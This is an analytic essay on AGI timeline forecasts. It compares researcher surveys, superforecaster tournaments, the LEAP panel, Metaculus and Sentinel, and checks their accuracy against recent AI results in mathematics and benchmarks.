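In AI Impacts' *FAQ* of 31 October 2025, Grace answered common criticisms of the survey, including that only 15% of the people contacted took part. Grace replies that this is normal or better for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. A similarly sized survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025 got 4%. These comparisons show that AI Impacts did its job well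 by the standards of the field, but not that the other 85% would have given the same answers.

A more serious complaint is that people who worry about AI, or expect it soon, may have been more willing to take part. Grace points out that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few people can have quit on seeing what it was about. Only about a tenth of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

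Her strongest evidence concerns the risk of extinction. Respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median probability, 5%, as everyone else. This doesn't show whether the survey's dates are biased. The best evidence on that is a comparison of 369 respondents with 589 people who didn't respond. Women, researchers in industry and highly cited authors were all less likely to take part, but most such characteristics had no clear relationship with when people expected HLMI. One exception was where people had studied. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and people in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, so correcting for this would make the survey's date slightly earlier.

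Critics also say that nobody has a sound basis for such predictions, so collecting thousands of them is pointless. Grace largely accepts the premise. She writes that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and lists inconsistency between question wordings as one of the survey's most serious weaknesses. But she argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because a decision to rush a technology or regulate it carefully depends on a guess about its effects. In her view, the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

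This is a good reason to run the survey, but a weaker reason to trust its estimate of 2047. Averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares, and question wording shifts the answers of whole groups, by 17 years in one case and 69 in another. Surveying ten times as many people would make the estimates of 2040 and 2057 more precise but wouldn't narrow the gap between them.

### From 2061 to 2047

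AI Impacts has asked these questions since 2016, with almost the same wording each time, so changes between surveys are easier to interpret than the dates themselves. Grace and colleagues give these results for the first three:

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
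| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The HLMI median moved by one year in the six years to 2022, then by 13 years in the 14 months before the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in those 14 months. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 median as 2059 and revised it after improving its data cleaning.

The 2023 survey covered six venues instead of two, but this doesn't explain the change, because respondents from the original two conferences and the four new venues gave HLMI dates only about three months apart.

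Expectations for particular tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, respondents moved 21 earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. Most of these tasks were already expected in less than a decade, so their dates had less room to move, but the HLMI forecast still moved by about a third of the remaining time. The new chatbots seem to have changed researchers' general sense of where AI was heading more than their estimates for any particular skill.

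AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Grace was still describing the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated 2047 as the latest large survey result in early 2026. AI Impacts has since published the new results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title suggests that expected dates have moved earlier again. Even these respondents answered in 2024, without knowing what AI would do in mathematics over the next two years.

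### Checking the milestones

The 39 tasks offer a way to check the researchers' forecasts before 2047. The survey counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year, even if no lab chose to.

One of the nearest milestones was building a website that takes payments, including the secure payment system, from a set of specifications and "without more input from humans". The researchers gave this at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028. Coding agents can do it now, so the forecast was reasonable, though its date was a little late.

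The Putnam competition is a notoriously hard mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. The milestone was to "perform as well as the best human entrants", and the researchers gave AI at least even odds of doing so by 2033. In November 2025, much sooner than the survey implied, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90.

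The forecast for research mathematics was further off. The survey's median year was 2050 for AI to be able to take a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and "solve one without more input from humans". AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, in November 2026. A proof that needed mathematicians to guide the AI would not strictly meet the condition about human input. But the milestone requires only that a leading lab *could* build an AI that meets it within a year, and it is hard to believe that the labs are still 24 years away from that.

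The researchers also seem to have misjudged which tasks are hard. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve such a problem or routinely produce theorems fit for top journals, but mathematics did not take 20 years longer than fiction.

These examples are a lopsided test that makes the researchers look too cautious. Three years after the survey, it is possible to show that a forecast of 2040 was too late, but not yet that it was too early. Mathematics is also a favorable case because computers can check the answers. HLMI requires machines to be better at *every* task, so its date depends on whichever task takes longest. The survey's list includes physically installing the electrical wiring in a new house, which the researchers expected in 2040, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is very little help in predicting when a robot will be able to do that.

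Still, the mathematical results cast doubt on the 2047 date in particular. The researchers' forecasts put the solution of a Millennium Prize problem three years after HLMI, which implied that it was harder than any job people do. The forecasts were consistent, since no human had solved the remaining problems either, but the researchers were wrong to expect machines to master all ordinary work first. It is difficult to say which way the date should move as a result. AI may be progressing faster than they thought, or mathematics may have been easier for it than ordinary work such as wiring a house.

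## Superforecasters and forecasting platforms

Superforecasters have a strong forecasting record, which the surveyed researchers lack, but they usually know less about AI. They earned the title in a competition that a US intelligence research agency launched in 2010, in which volunteers assigned probabilities to world events. The usual score for such a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If an event happens, someone who gave it an 80% chance scores 0.04, and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49. The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team, gave the title to people who kept scoring well over many questions, where one lucky guess makes little difference. Henshall notes that the team's forecasts were reportedly 30% more accurate than those of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

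### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which Hadshar wrote with the institute, describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts refined their forecasts over four stages, partly in teams, and competed for prizes for explaining their reasoning well in writing. The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for long-run questions it used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives forecasters a reason to think hard, but it doesn't penalize a mistake that everyone shares.

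A forecasting question also needs an answer that someone can check, and people disagree about what counts as AGI. The institute therefore asked how likely it was that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists by each of three dates. Bostrom was born in 1973 and would be 127 at the last of them, so forecasters presumably treated him as a stand-in for informed opinion. The median answers were:

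| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27–32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12–15 people) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only (5 people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The spread of the superforecasters' answers, measured by the standard deviation, fell by 42% during the tournament, while the spread among the five AI experts tripled. The superforecasters may have come to agree more because good arguments persuaded them, or because the scoring rewarded moving toward the group.

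### Where 2070 comes from

Forecasters were not asked for a year in the Bostrom question. The superforecasters' median must lie between 2050 and 2100, but Henshall doesn't explain how he arrived at 2070, and Hadshar gives no median year for this question.

The simplest method is to draw a straight line between the last two points, 21% in 2050 and 75% in 2100. The line rises 54 percentage points in 50 years, so it takes about 27 years to rise the 29 points from 21% to 50%, reaching 50% in about 2077.

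A lognormal curve, which has a long tail of late dates, gives an earlier median. If the curve starts in 2022, the two points are 28 and 78 years away, and the curve through them reaches 50% after about 49 years, in 2071. It also gives about 0.4% by 2030, fairly close to the superforecasters' 1%. TIME probably used a similar method, but an equally reasonable one would have given a date seven years later.

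On another question, the superforecasters did estimate the year when a single AI system would do four things: answer questions well in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play, and pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to catch it out. Their median estimate was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120.

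The institute surveyed participants again between November 2022 and February 2023, without rewarding accuracy. It defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation. The 78 superforecasters gave this a median 13% chance by 2070, whereas in Henshall's comparison superforecasters gave AGI a 50% chance by that year. Superforecasters are evidently as sensitive to wording as AI researchers are.

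Some of the superforecasters' later answers are inconsistent. They gave a 3.8% chance that world output would, by 2070, exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in a single year, but only a 3% chance that this would happen by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second probability can't be lower than the first. The 13% comes from the same survey, so it is hard to rely much on that figure either.

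### Comparing the dates fairly

Henshall's three median years of 2033, 2047 and 2070 differ partly because the forecasters answered at different times. The superforecasters' tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, while the researchers answered in October 2023. In their 2022 survey, the researchers' median was 2060, about ten years earlier than the superforecasters' 2070. The gap grew to 23 years when the researchers' median moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

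Superforecasters also predicted later dates than the experts in the same tournament, so timing doesn't explain the whole difference. A straight line through the experts' answers to the Bostrom question reaches 50% in about 2056, some 21 years before the equivalent date for superforecasters. There were few experts, and some specialized in nuclear or biological risks instead of AI, but the five AI experts gave almost the same answers as the whole expert group for 2050 and 2100.

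Henshall's list makes superforecasters look further from the researchers than they were, and much closer to Epoch's model than they were. Epoch's model gave even odds by 2033 of transformative AI, defined as a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The institute used the same term for a jump in world output, to which superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance by 2070. The two definitions aren't identical, since Epoch's sets no growth rate, but they are closer to each other than either is to Bostrom saying that AGI exists.

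Not all successful forecasters agreed with the tournament's group. Hadshar reports that in January 2023 Samotsvety, a team with an excellent forecasting record and a strong interest in AI, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. It defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who could consult experts. The tournament's superforecasters had given a 1% chance of Bostrom's affirmation by the same year. The different definitions can't explain much of this gap. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, says that people join Samotsvety partly because they think AI is important, which may make its forecasts too early. It also says that the tournament's superforecasters knew less about AI, and that some of their predictions about growth in training compute had already proved wrong.

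### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models also scored far higher than expected on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading long texts). Superforecasters had given these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

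These four errors are related, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to make all of them. Even so, the superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI, the subject that matters here.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The superforecasters' caution helped them on climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, which was closer to the actual $7.50 than the experts' $3.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, but by less than the experts did. Expecting little change works well on most subjects but badly on one that is changing fast. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that extends the current trend.

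None of this directly shows who is right about AGI. The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their views on long-term risks. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and that forecast can be checked in four years.

People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and an AI newsletter, predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they were far from typical.

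| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
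| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on most of the test scores but were wrong by a factor of about two on revenue and three on public concern. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. This makes sense, because someone can predict rapidly rising scores and still think they are weak evidence that AI can replace human workers. Epoch AI identifies the significance of high scores as a crucial point of disagreement between Erdil, who has long expected AGI to take decades, and Eli Lifland, a co-author of "AI 2027", so a correct forecast about FrontierMath doesn't settle their argument.

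Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecasts were also mostly too slow. But most forecasters, including Todd, rightly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by then, which is some evidence for the view that AI's abilities would run well ahead of its economic impact.

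### The institute's newer panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of a survey held between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. This is a high standard for office work, but it does not require a robot that can do physical work such as wiring a house.

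In the survey, experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80% that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median estimate of the year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree before 2100. Including it lowers the experts' probability for 2050 from 50% to 40%. Their overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, and 62.5% is halfway between, so a straight line puts the unconditional median in 2057 or 2058. This is approximate because it treats the two median answers as though one person had given both. The superforecasters' unconditional median must also be later than 2047, probably in the 2050s if their forecast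 is about as spread out as the experts'.

The superforecasters gave a much later date than the experts on the Bostrom question in 2022, but a slightly earlier one in 2026. Their 2070 and 2047 dates are not directly comparable, because the definition changed, the newer date is conditional, and the panel's superforecasters may be different people. They also expected AI to manage, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours by a median date of 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

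The experts and superforecasters may still be underestimating how fast AI is improving. When the survey opened, the best AI could do 1.5-hour tasks at that reliability, and both groups expected AI to handle tasks of about 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organization METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

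LEAP has since held at least two more surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers one from May and June 2026, in which the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers AI's benefits. The spring survey seems to be the panel's latest on when AGI will arrive.

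### Asking people about other people's opinions

Surveys about AI can easily mislead. One of the panel's first reports wrongly said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would best match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. In November 2025 the blogger titotal, following up a criticism by Yarrow Bouchard, pointed out that the survey had actually asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030.

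The difference can be large. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expert should answer about 36% (0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 = 36.1). Someone else could give the same answer with different views about AI and the panel. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so it isn't clear what the average of 23% means.

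The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Karger defended asking about the panel's votes, which can be counted in 2030, because an opinion about whether progress was "rapid" can't be scored. He also thought the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings, because several pieces of evidence supported each of them. titotal accepted much of this but wanted the panel to also ask people for their own view. That seems right, since a survey can include both a question that can be scored and one about what people believe.

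The AGI question has a milder form of this problem because it depends on whether most of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists, just as the 2022 question depended on whether Bostrom would say so. An expert who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will take five years to admit it should answer 2045.

The institute's summaries have drawn another complaint. In February 2026 it reported that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability, by 2028. Good Judgment, a company that employs many superforecasters, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the full report told "a very different story". Either way, 2028 looks late, because according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, November 2026), AI forecasters already equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, including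 those on ForecastBench.

### Metaculus and Sentinel

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus without having to qualify. Each user spreads probability over possible dates, and the site combines these forecasts into a "Community Prediction", giving recent ones more weight. The site's main AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), had about 1,500 forecasters by February 2025.

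The question defines AGI by four conditions that one system must meet. One is passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the question. Another is having general robotic abilities. 80,000 Hours argues that the definition is both too strict and too loose. A system that could do any office job would fail if it couldn't control a robot, but a system could meet all four conditions without being able to carry out a long project or have an original scientific idea.

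The forecast has moved a long way:

| Date of forecast | Median for AGI on Metaculus |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2040 |
| December 2024 | 2031 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 |

Henshall's article came out between the first two of these, when the median was probably in the 2030s. If he had included it, readers would have seen a group of forecasters much closer to Epoch's model than to the superforecasters. The February 2025 forecast was also very wide, with the middle half of the probability running from October 2026 to April 2038. The March 2026 figure, from a copy of the page kept by Longterm Wiki, is more than two years later than the one before it, even though Epoch had measured faster AI progress. The robotics condition may partly explain this, since better mathematics and programming don't help a system meet it.

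Metaculus also had an easier question about "weak" AGI, with a median of 2028 in October 2022. According to Hadshar, the four-part question that the tournament's superforecasters answered was harder than this one and easier than the main Metaculus question. Someone who agreed with Metaculus would therefore have answered between 2028 and 2040. In the same month, the superforecasters answered 2060, at least 20 years later, even though the definitions were close. Metaculus users are unusually interested in AI, and as with Samotsvety, that interest may explain both why they know more about it and why they expect AGI sooner.

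More recent forecasts by specialists in the subject are earlier still. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In the spring, LEAP's superforecasters had given a date about 19 years later, but they were forecasting when a panel would agree that AGI exists, and they answered before the summer and autumn's results in mathematics.

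AI forecasters now match the best people, but Alexander says researchers still need to learn how quickly the AIs' accuracy falls on unusual kinds of question. AI forecasters therefore may not be able to settle the matter yet.
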